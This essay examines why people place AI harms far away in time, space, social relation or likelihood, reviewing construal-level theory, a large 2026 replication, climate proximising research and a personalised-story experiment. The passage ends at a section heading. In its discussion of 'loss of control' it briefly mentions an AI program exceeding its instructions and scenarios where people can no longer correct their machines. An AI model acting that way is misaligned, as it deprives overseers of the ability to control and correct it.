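# Why people place the harms of AI far away: the psychology, the rhetoric and the effect on priorities

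## What it means to place a harm far away

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some harm, and many people expect it to do more. Some people think the serious harm is several decades away. Others expect it to fall on another country or another profession, or doubt that it is real at all. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far something seems from oneself, here and now. This matters in practice because researchers, companies and governments have limited time and money, and people who want to leave a problem alone often say it is too remote to act on.

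Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated pictures, recordings or video that pass for real) and lost work. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry about existential risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that or another stated level of ability.

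Definitions of AGI differ. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses the term for machines that reach or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks. The computer scientist Andrew Ng uses it for AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, including learning to drive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. A machine could meet Price's definition years before it met Ng's, so two people who agree about the technology can still give different dates for AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it unmeasurable, while others suspect that companies like it for that reason, because it is easy to claim progress towards an undefined milestone. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way of measuring general intelligence in March 2026, but forecasters don't have to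 use it.

### The four dimensions

The usual account of psychological distance comes from Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*. They measure distance from the self in the here and now, and say a thing can be distant in time, space, social relation or hypotheticality. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* describes these dimensions more plainly as when, where, to whom and whether. Construal-level theory adds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones.

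In an interview that Fast Company posted in February 2026, Ng said AGI was "decades away." He was placing a technology far off in time. The claim applies to a harm only if that harm requires AGI, and fraud, for example, does not.

Saying that a harm happens "in other countries" places it far away in space. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a Polish survey that comes close to an example. Researchers asked a representative sample about the risk from AI to "you and your close ones", to someone in the same city, to a citizen, and to a person in the world, and the perceived risk rose at each step outward. But a person somewhere in the world is both farther away than a neighbour and more of a stranger, so the answers don't show which difference explains the rise.

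When people see AI as a threat to other people's jobs rather than their own, the distance is almost entirely social. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, surveyed over 1,500 workers in the United States. About 24 percent called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42 percent called it a threat to the availability or quality of jobs more broadly. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* calls this a "vibes gap". Both figures come from the same survey of workers in the same country, and they differ in whose jobs the workers were judging.

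Calling a harm "science fiction" places it far away by making it seem hypothetical. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the phrase in July 2026 when he urged policymakers not to act on fears about AI. In the interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called both the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense". *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* divides hypothetical distance into two parts, the gap between real and imagined things and the gap between probable and improbable ones. The phrase "science fiction" treats a scenario as improbable because it is imagined. Every kind of accident is only imagined until it first happens, so the fact that a scenario has never occurred does not settle how probable it is.

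Trope and Liberman hold that the four distances go together in people's minds. They can still vary separately in the world, and even within a single sentence. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher from the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That places the catastrophe very near in time but gives little idea of its likelihood, since "could" covers anything from one chance in a thousand to nine in ten.

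### Placement, evidence and priority

Distancing means placing a harm far away on any of the four dimensions, whether or not the evidence supports doing so. The term is not a criticism. Someone who has never thought about AI and dismisses it as a matter for the next century is distancing, and so is a forecaster who has read every relevant study and predicts the harm for 2090.

Three questions need separate answers: where a person places the harm, whether the evidence supports that placement, and whether the distance, if real, is a reason to give the harm less priority. People who argue about AI often answer one of these and think they have answered another.

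The gap between EIG's 24 and 42 percent could exist without any self-deception. Suppose AI threatens a quarter of American careers. Then about a quarter of workers should see a threat to their own career, and all workers should see a threat to jobs more broadly, which is a wider gap than EIG found. Showing that workers are wrong requires knowing whose careers are actually exposed. The Phoenix Center (2026), a policy institute in Washington, claims to have found an error of this kind. Its chief economist, George S. Ford, says that workers who have used AI come to see their own jobs as at risk, and that the "comfortable distance" most workers keep between everyone's job and their own reflects inexperience. His argument is about evidence, as a charge of error must be, but it holds only if experience explains the difference. The workers who use AI most may also have the jobs most exposed to it.

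Expecting AGI at a late date is also no error when someone has good grounds for it, as one senior employee of an AI company did. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that he had moved to a longer timeline because of how new models were improving. They had become much better at mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can easily check the answer, but this skill had not carried over, as he had thought it might, to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. Such grounds can go out of date. The article adds that by January 2026 many people thought newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, were changing the situation.

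Axios points out that Huang sells more chips the more AI grows and the less governments restrict it. Huang has suggested that some AI companies talk about safety in the hope of regulations that favour them. Both suspicions about motive may be correct, but neither is evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

If a harm really is remote, whether it deserves less attention depends on which dimension it is remote on, because the arguments differ. For likelihood, Price gives a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in ten million flights. He proposes that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. Someone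 who puts the chance of such a disaster at one percent thinks it very unlikely, yet that estimate is a hundred thousand times Price's limit. One objection is that a large enough imagined disaster would then justify forbidding nearly anything. Price grants that the objection has force in general, but replies that it does not apply here because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply therefore depends on how well the evidence supports those estimates.

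Price's rule does not cover distance in time. A harm that is certain to come in forty years is no smaller because it is delayed, unless one thinks that people who live later count for less. The better argument for postponing work on it is that nobody can yet do anything useful. The Collingridge dilemma weighs against waiting: while a technology is young, its effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are plain, it is often too late to change them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a University of Cambridge page, describes this dilemma and recommends studying effects five to fifteen years ahead as a compromise. Distance in space or social relation raises the moral question of whether harm to strangers abroad matters less than harm at home, which forecasting cannot settle.

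Some experimental evidence also supports treating felt distance and priority as separate. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used personalised AI simulations to make two long-term policy risks feel closer to participants. The risks did feel closer in both experiments, but participants' attitudes changed less consistently.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers on AI usually speak of "near-term" and "long-term" issues and seldom use the language of psychological distance. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how other writers used the two terms and found that they mix the timing of an issue's impact on society with three other things: how capable the systems behind the issue are (current or much more advanced), how certain and well understood the impact is, and how extreme it is. Each of the four is a matter of degree.

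The mixture occurs even within single definitions. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on the date, while the second depends on how advanced AI is. An issue that arises today but will grow much worse as AI advances therefore fits both definitions, and neither covers an effect of today's AI that appears only in thirty years.

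The two authors worry most about the second sort of case. Unjust decisions by current algorithms might produce inequality that is very hard to reverse, and systems that run on personal data might slowly change what people regard as private. These would be long-term impacts of near-term capabilities, and researchers who use only two categories are apt to miss them. The public, too, seems to separate when the technology will arrive from when it will do harm. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults, using forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to occur.

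Certainty and extremity have less to do with time than with why someone picks a problem to work on. Ng appealed to certainty in 2015 when he explained that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody has set foot there, so he saw no way to worry about it productively. The funder Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it said that, other things equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply. The two motives conflict, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the division among researchers.

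Only two of their four dimensions match those of the psychologists. Timing is distance in time, and certainty is roughly hypothetical distance. Capability is a condition that must hold before a harm can occur, and extremity is no kind of distance at all, though it is easy to mistake an enormous harm for an unlikely one. Space and social relation have no place in the scheme. Three harms show how the dimensions separate:

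| Harm | Capability it needs | Timing of the impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | Current systems | Now | High: it already happens | Usually limited for each victim, but with many victims |
| Mass job loss | Disputed: current systems or better ones | Disputed: years or decades | Moderate for some losses, low for their scale | Large, short of extinction |
| Loss of control over AI | Much more advanced systems, for the gravest versions | Disputed, and possibly permanent | Low, with experts divided | Up to extinction |

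Fraud and loss of control sit near opposite ends in most columns, which is probably why the two-box scheme survives. Job loss doesn't fit neatly into either box because it can be mild or severe. Gallup found in 2026 that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, but a reduction might mean a slightly smaller workforce or the loss of half of all jobs, which Huang dismissed. "Loss of control" also covers a range, from one program that exceeds its instructions to a world in which people can no longer correct their machines, and the more extreme outcomes are less certain.

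Ordinary people seem to sense some of this. In the survey behind *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 participants rated how likely they thought various AI outcomes were within ten years, with positive figures meaning likely and negative ones unlikely. Misuse by criminals, a wider category than fraud, averaged 67.7 percent. AI that humans can no longer control averaged 18.1, and AI that destroys humanity averaged minus 19.8. On average, then, participants rated loss of control as likely and extinction as unlikely, although debates about the "long term" routinely treat the two as one worry.

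### Two opposite complaints

One complaint is that people wrongly treat AI catastrophe as a distant problem. Price makes it against critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. His chief target is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial makes the opposite complaint, that people wrongly overlook present harms. Those who make this second complaint often blame the neglect on the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. In 2016, the researcher Kate Crawford was already calling worries about existential risk a distraction from AI's "very real problems".

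The two sides do not always address each other's arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data meant to show that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. Etzioni's evidence was about timing, but Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreement was over how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today.

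Each complaint needs its own proof. Anyone who says that people wrongly postpone catastrophe must show that it is nearer or more likely than they suppose, or that it deserves work now even if they have the date right. The complaint that people wrongly overlook present harms requires proof that those harms get less attention than their severity warrants, and the distraction hypothesis also requires proof that talk of extinction takes attention away from them. Proving one complaint would not refute the other. Both would be fair against a government that postponed all work on catastrophic risk and also did very little about fraud or biased decisions.

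## Experiments on psychological distance

Those who think people wrongly treat AI catastrophe as remote often explain the mistake by arguing that a harm that seems decades away is hard to picture in detail, and that people aren't moved to act on harms they can't picture. The argument borrows from construal-level theory. It assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly and that abstract thinking makes them care less, but only the first assumption is part of the theory. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 11,775 people and found little support for it.

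### What construal-level theory claims

Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope set out an early version of the theory in a 1998 paper on how people decide about the near and the distant future. Their 2010 account covers all four dimensions of distance. They use "construe" to mean forming a mental picture of something, and the "level" of a construal is how abstract that picture is.

When an event seems distant, people picture it in simpler, more general terms, with less context, and think more about its purpose than about the steps it involves. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

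The theory also explains why this should happen. According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary that defends the theory, higher-level constructs change less over distance. Someone who expects to lock a door next year may not know which door or what kind of lock, but the purpose will still be to secure the house.

In the theory, the level of construal then affects judgement and behaviour, and psychologists call these effects downstream consequences. Earlier experiments reported that distance changed how well people expected to perform a task, how they evaluated an essay and how many hours they were willing to volunteer. Researchers attributed these changes to the level of construal.

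The theory connects distance to action, but it doesn't hold that abstract mental pictures generally motivate people less. Liberman and Trope proposed in 1998 that people give more weight to how desirable an outcome is when deciding about the distant future, and to how feasible it is when deciding about the near future. Applied to AI, this could mean nearly the reverse of the usual argument: people care a great deal about preventing extinction while it is a distant abstraction, and lose enthusiasm once they see what prevention would require of them next year.

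Research on how psychological distance affects moral judgement has produced conflicting results. In 2008 Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged distant wrongs more harshly, and distant virtuous acts more favourably, than near ones. Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but their result for social distance agreed with the 2008 finding.

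Eyal, Liberman and Trope replied in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances* that, within the theory, a person who asks why someone did wrong may think of excuses. This is plausible, but it means abstract thinking can make a moral judgement either harsher or milder, so the theory does not firmly predict whether a distant AI catastrophe will leave people unmoved.

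### The 2026 replication

In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues pooled the older experiments on the first link, from distance to abstraction, and estimated a medium-sized effect. But the median experiment had only 70 participants. Small studies often find large effects by chance, and the literature becomes misleading if studies that find no effect stay unpublished. In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data with a correction for this bias and estimated an effect near zero.

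Calderon and colleagues therefore set up a new test in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions, and registered their main analyses before collecting data. Each participant took part in one of four experiments. All four used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists up to 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person chooses.

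The experiment on time copied one by Liberman and Trope from 1998. Participants imagined doing things such as painting a room, either tomorrow or next year. The experiment on space copied one that Fujita and colleagues published in 2006. Participants imagined activities in a new home near their own city or near a distant one. Those in Gothenburg, for example, imagined a home just outside Gothenburg or just outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 kilometres away.

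The team found no suitable original studies for the other two dimensions, so it adapted the same format. For social distance, participants imagined another person doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might picture Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and shared none of them. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move house. The move depended on a job that the friend had either a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of getting.

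The results below are given as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A positive *d* means that people thought more abstractly about distant things, as the theory predicts. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Dimension | Near and far conditions | Original effect | Effect in the 2026 replication |
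|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 (0.18 to 1.66), 32 people | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16), 2,941 people |
| Space | Home near own city; home near a distant city | 0.55 (0.06 to 1.03), 68 people | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11), 2,973 people |
| Social relation | Similar person; dissimilar person | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19), 2,926 people |
| Likelihood | 95 percent chance; 5 percent chance | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11), 2,936 people |

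Only time had an effect in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and that effect was 9 percent of the original size. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, against 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow, a difference of about a third of one answer. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, but another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

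The results for social distance seemed to contradict the theory outright, because participants chose more abstract descriptions for people who resembled them. They apparently did so because they picked the more flattering description for someone like themselves, and in this questionnaire that was usually the abstract one. A reviewer had warned before the study began that the abstract descriptions might sound nicer than the concrete ones, and a pretest with 300 people confirmed that they did.

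When the team adjusted for valence, the positive or negative tone of a thing, the social effect disappeared (0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07). The same adjustment slightly raised the estimate for time, to 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19), and left space and likelihood at 0.03. Adjusting for valence therefore removes the result that contradicted the theory, but only time shows an effect in the direction the theory predicts.

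If distance affects concern only through abstraction, its total effect is roughly its effect on abstraction multiplied by abstraction's effect on concern, so a small effect on abstraction limits the total. Suppose that moving a harm from tomorrow to next year raises abstraction by 0.12 standard deviations, the more favourable estimate for time, and that a full standard deviation of abstraction lowers concern by half a standard deviation, which is generous. Distance would then lower concern by 0.06 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice in ordinary life. Calderon and colleagues raise a similar puzzle about the older literature, which reports large downstream effects that such a small effect on abstraction could hardly produce.

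People may still care less about distant harms because they think the harm will miss them or that someone will solve the problem first. Neither reason requires them to picture the harm abstractly.

### The reply, and how much it changes

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* disputes the replication. It argues that many participants were inattentive, that some did not answer in their native language, and that some translations lost the intent of the original materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or confounded with valence, and argues that the manipulation checks did not test the actual manipulations. It reports an effect of distance in time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication study.

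Inattention was common. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about the instructions they had just followed, and 21.5 percent failed it in the experiment on time. When Calderon and colleagues reran the analysis without these people, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero (−0.004 to 0.17). The reanalysis doesn't fully rule out inattention as an explanation for the small effect, because someone can pass a single multiple-choice question and still answer the rest carelessly. But if inattention had hidden a large effect, removing more than a fifth of the sample should have increased the estimate.

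The objection about language has a similar problem. If poor translation had spoiled the results, the effect should have been larger where laboratories used the original English wording, but the team found no evidence that country or language mattered. Translators also checked each version by translating it back into English. The comparison between laboratories is fairly imprecise, though, because each one contributed an average of about 37 people to each experiment, so a moderate difference between languages could have gone unnoticed.

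The critics have a point about the manipulation checks. Participants rated how near or far the instructions felt, but the team had each of them rate instructions from an experiment they had not taken part in, to avoid relying on their memory of their own condition. The ratings differed strongly between the near and far versions of every experiment, with effects from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. This shows that "next year" feels further off than "tomorrow" to someone who is asked about it, but not whether brushing one's teeth next year felt far off to the people who were imagining it.

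But calling the manipulations weak also casts doubt on the theory's earlier evidence. The contrast between "tomorrow" and "next year" comes from Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment, and the replication team worked from the original materials. If that contrast is too weak to show the effect in 2,941 people, the effect of 0.92 among 32 people was probably not a sound measurement either.

The questionnaire may also be a poor instrument. It measures only whether people describe an action by its purpose or its method, which is one part of what the theory means by abstraction. Scores did change strongly in a pretest when researchers asked people directly to think more abstractly or more concretely (an effect of 1.42). Calderon and colleagues chose the questionnaire because four other measures had failed the same kind of test. On Liberman's advice, they also left out tasks based on visual perception.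 So the questionnaire can detect at least one kind of abstract thinking, and distance seems to produce very little of it.

Other designs have produced better results for the theory. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes an experiment in which each participant considered both near and distant events. The experiment used a refined measure of abstraction and found a significant effect of distance in time. Comparing each person's responses with one another removes the large differences between individuals, which makes small effects easier to detect. However, participants can also see which contrast interests the researcher, and some may answer accordingly.

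These positive results conflict with the replication less than the tone of the dispute suggests. The replication also found a small effect of time, which was slightly larger after the adjustment for valence. The new study, the reanalysis and the repeated-measures experiment all concern time too. If they are right, distance in time makes people think somewhat more abstractly. That would not show that distance in space, social relation or likelihood has the same effect.

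Other evidence also points to small effects. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already tried to repeat two experiments in which unlikely events led to more abstract thinking. They used samples of 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and neither attempt found the effect. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate. Complaints about the wording of four experiments can't explain that result, although the conference summary gives little detail to check.

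*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, recommends that researchers consider how theories should change as evidence accumulates, rather than treat the replication simply as a success or failure for the theory. That is reasonable advice for psychologists, but someone trying to explain public attitudes to AI has a more immediate need for an effect large enough to account for them, and experiments on the four dimensions haven't reliably shown one.

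These findings don't prove that people picture an AI catastrophe vividly. Participants in the replication, mostly young adults with an average age of about 22, thought about brushing their teeth and paying the rent. An AI catastrophe has no familiar details to fill in, whatever its date. If people picture it vaguely, this may be because nobody has ever seen one. In that case a different remedy would be needed, since moving the date closer would not make the event more familiar.

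### What climate research found about proximising

Since before the debate about AI, climate campaigners have worried that people see climate change as a problem for later generations and other countries. They have tried to counter this by proximising, which means presenting a risk so that it feels closer to the audience, for example with a message about floods in the reader's own town.

In 2023 Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed this research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*. They found that most people already see climate change as near, and that reducing its distance does not reliably increase action. Distance therefore cannot explain inaction among much of the public, and the second finding suggests that removing it may not be enough even among people who do see climate change as distant.

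The two findings may be connected. A message can't bring climate change much closer to someone who already regards it as close, so the disappointing results may reflect a lack of room for change. If AI catastrophe does seem remote to most people, a message about it could have a larger effect, so it is risky to apply the climate results directly to AI. But the review also gives a reason to measure how distant a harm seems to people before trying to change their view, because climate campaigners wrongly assumed that people saw climate change as distant.

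Brügger and colleagues, who experimented with near and distant presentations of climate change in the 2010s, reasoned from construal-level theory that a nearer presentation may change what people base their decisions on without making them more willing to act overall. For instance, fear might matter more to someone thinking about local damage, and general scepticism more to someone thinking about distant damage. A study that measured only average willingness to act could miss such a change. If so, a campaign that presents climate change as near might also win over some people and put off others.

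### The As-If Machine

Most messages meant to make a threat feel closer are the same for everyone, so people may still see a local flood as someone else's problem. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried to address this with a system that builds the scenario from facts about each participant's life. *The As-If Machine* (October 2026) reports two experiments with the system, one on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and one on a cyberattack on satellites with 894.

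Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The system, which runs on a large language model, used each person's answers to write the opening of a scenario and forecast how the event would affect them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system offered a short continuation, which they could accept or ignore.

In the science funding study, the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist's appointment, caused by cuts to grants that train specialists. In the satellite study, an attack disrupted the participant's everyday life. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the topic, which for science funding was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The other used the same writing system on an irrelevant topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

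The effects below show by how many standard deviations participants who wrote a personalised story outscored each comparison group, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Topic | Comparison group | Closeness | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Science funding | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
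| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Satellite security | Wrote on an unrelated topic | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The effects on closeness were almost the same for the two topics, but the effects on support for policy were very different. The experts' stories also affected closeness and support differently. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that reading about the cured girl made science funding feel about 0.4 standard deviations closer, but left people no more supportive of it than writing about a celebrity did.

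The researchers think the topics differed because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellites in the previous two years. In the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7 percent for satellites. In the first experiment, people who knew little about science funding did change their attitudes, by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the expert's story, while the effect among better-informed people was close to zero.

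The experiments also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were. The questions about policy changed the most. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants how much American science had benefited them over the past decade and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. A story about a future delay in treatment doesn't obviously bear on past benefits.

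The second experiment used seven questions, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut funding for satellite security. The researchers looked for signs that the match between story and questions explained the difference and found none. Only an experiment that asked the same kind of questions about both topics could rule that explanation out.

It is also unclear what the system changed. Participants received new information, thought about their own lives, wrote a story and rated the result straight afterwards. The study didn't test these steps separately or check whether the effects lasted. In the satellite experiment, the scale for closeness included a question about whether an attack felt abstract or concrete, so the experiment can't test whether distance causes abstraction.

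Participants' comments suggest that a similar story about AI would face two problems. The first is that some people might not believe it. The 14-month wait helped some participants imagine the effect of the cuts, but others didn't find it credible. In the satellite experiment, someone called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The second problem is that a personal story can distract people from the policy it is meant to illustrate. About 13 percent of the complaints in the study of science funding came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament and paid less attention to funding. A participant who imagines losing a job to AI might likewise worry about the job without forming a view on how to regulate AI.

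The researchers acknowledge a further reason for caution, which is that someone could use the method to make an invented risk feel personally relevant. An increase in felt closeness therefore shows that a story had an effect, but not how near or likely the harm is.

### Experiments on the risks of AI

Few experiments have applied psychological distance directly to the risks of AI, and the best known of the related ones address slightly different questions. The As-If Machine uses AI, but neither of its topics is a risk from AI. The replication, which concerns household tasks, and the climate research do not study AI risks either.

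Menon and Zhang's survey comes closest to testing proximising, because it varied the date people were given for transformative AI. Earlier dates made people expect the technology sooner but did little to change when they expected job losses. The survey therefore can't show how people would react if they came to see the harm itself as near.

The Polish survey measured where people placed harm but didn't try to change this. Its results could also reflect comparative optimism, the tendency to judge oneself less likely than similar people to suffer a harm. In their experiments with news about AI, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi varied which harms people read about to test the distraction hypothesis, but they didn't vary how near any one harm seemed.

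In a direct test, researchers would describe a single harm, such as an AI system causing a city's power supply to fail, and vary only its date or place. They would then measure how far away the harm felt, how concretely participants pictured it, how likely they thought it was and what they wanted done. Researchers would need to ask about likelihood because people may take an early date as a sign that experts are confident. Concern might then rise because the harm seemed more probable rather than because it felt closer in time.

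The result might also depend on when researchers ran the test. If the Michigan team is right that closeness changes opinions mainly while they are unsettled, personalised stories about AI would work best on people who have heard little about it. That group is probably shrinking as news coverage of AI grows. The stories would also lose much of their influence if attitudes to AI became as partisan as attitudes to science funding.

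## Experiments on other biases in judging remote harms

Even if people picture a remote catastrophe no more abstractly than a near one, other habits of judgement could make it seem unlikely or unimportant. People tend to judge how likely a harm is by the examples they can remember, and they think they are safer than others. They also react weakly to the size of a harm, underestimate compound growth, and give less weight to later events.

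Surveys have measured the gap between the risk people see AI posing to themselves and the risk they see it posing to others, and one study of a Harvard audience has some bearing on the role of remembered examples. The other experiments below are about letters of the alphabet, drowned birds, sums of money and catastrophes in general, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses several of these biases to explain why people neglect the risk of extinction. He also warns readers not to enjoy accusing others of bias. He argues that anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first find the factual errors, because the psychology hardly matters without them. As an example of his own flawed judgement, he says that when he first thought about future technologies, AI gave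 him no anxiety, apparently because he expected the largest benefits from it.

### Harms without remembered examples

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people can search their memory more easily by first letter, so "kitchen" comes to mind sooner than "ask".

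The error is well established. A 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants found it again, with an effect of half a standard deviation, according to FORRT's *Availability*, a record of replications. The explanation for the error is less certain. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and the experiment used five of them. Someone who assumed that consonants usually come first would have got all five wrong without trying to think of any words.

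Other researchers have tested the explanation by asking people to recall either a few or many examples of something, on the theory that struggling to recall many makes the thing seem rarer. The Replication Index blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can account for all 200 significant results in that literature.

People can't recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that they instead try to imagine a story that leads to the event, and judge it very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. Experience limits which stories they think of. In 1962 Robert Kates found that people on flood plains seemed unable to imagine floods worse than those they had seen. Yudkowsky extends this to extinction, which nobody has witnessed, and concludes that people may underestimate its likelihood.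 By the same reasoning, loss of control over AI should seem less likely to people than AI-enabled fraud. But fraud already happens, so people who rank the two that way may be right.

Yudkowsky also relies on a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic deaths and underestimate quiet ones, possibly because newspapers do the same. Newspapers reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide was 23 percent rarer. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data. Across the three datasets, the number of cases in people's own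 social circles predicted their estimates, and media coverage added nothing to the prediction.

Pachur thinks that people discount examples they don't trust to be representative. If they do this with AI, a month of frightening headlines may change their estimates less than one friend losing a job to it. This probably doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody has a friend who has experienced it. Pachur also studied only estimates of frequency, and accepts that the media may still affect how risky something feels.

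Without real cases, people may fall back on films, which would make the danger seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a film about an accidental nuclear war, which makes one seem more likely for a while. BBC's *AI threats* quotes a British television presenter who told a researcher that, with no experience of the subject, "I think of the Terminator". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, is surprised that people don't use the comparison more, since history offers so little else to draw on. A film can also have the opposite effect if it lets people dismiss the idea as science fiction, as Huang did.

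*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The estimates of people who already knew the subject changed less. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern if the speakers described scenarios that newcomers had never imagined. But newcomers' estimates would also change more if they were hearing good arguments for the first time, and the researchers suggest that people were updating their beliefs. The audience was probably not typical of the public, since its median estimate was already 50 percent before the talk.

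Added detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. An account of an AI takeover that needs seven independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance, has only a 48 percent chance of coming true, and most readers would probably guess higher. A reassurance that relies on seven independent safeguards, each with a 90 percent chance of holding, has the same weakness, because there is a 52 percent chance that at least one will fail.

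### Thinking it will happen to someone else

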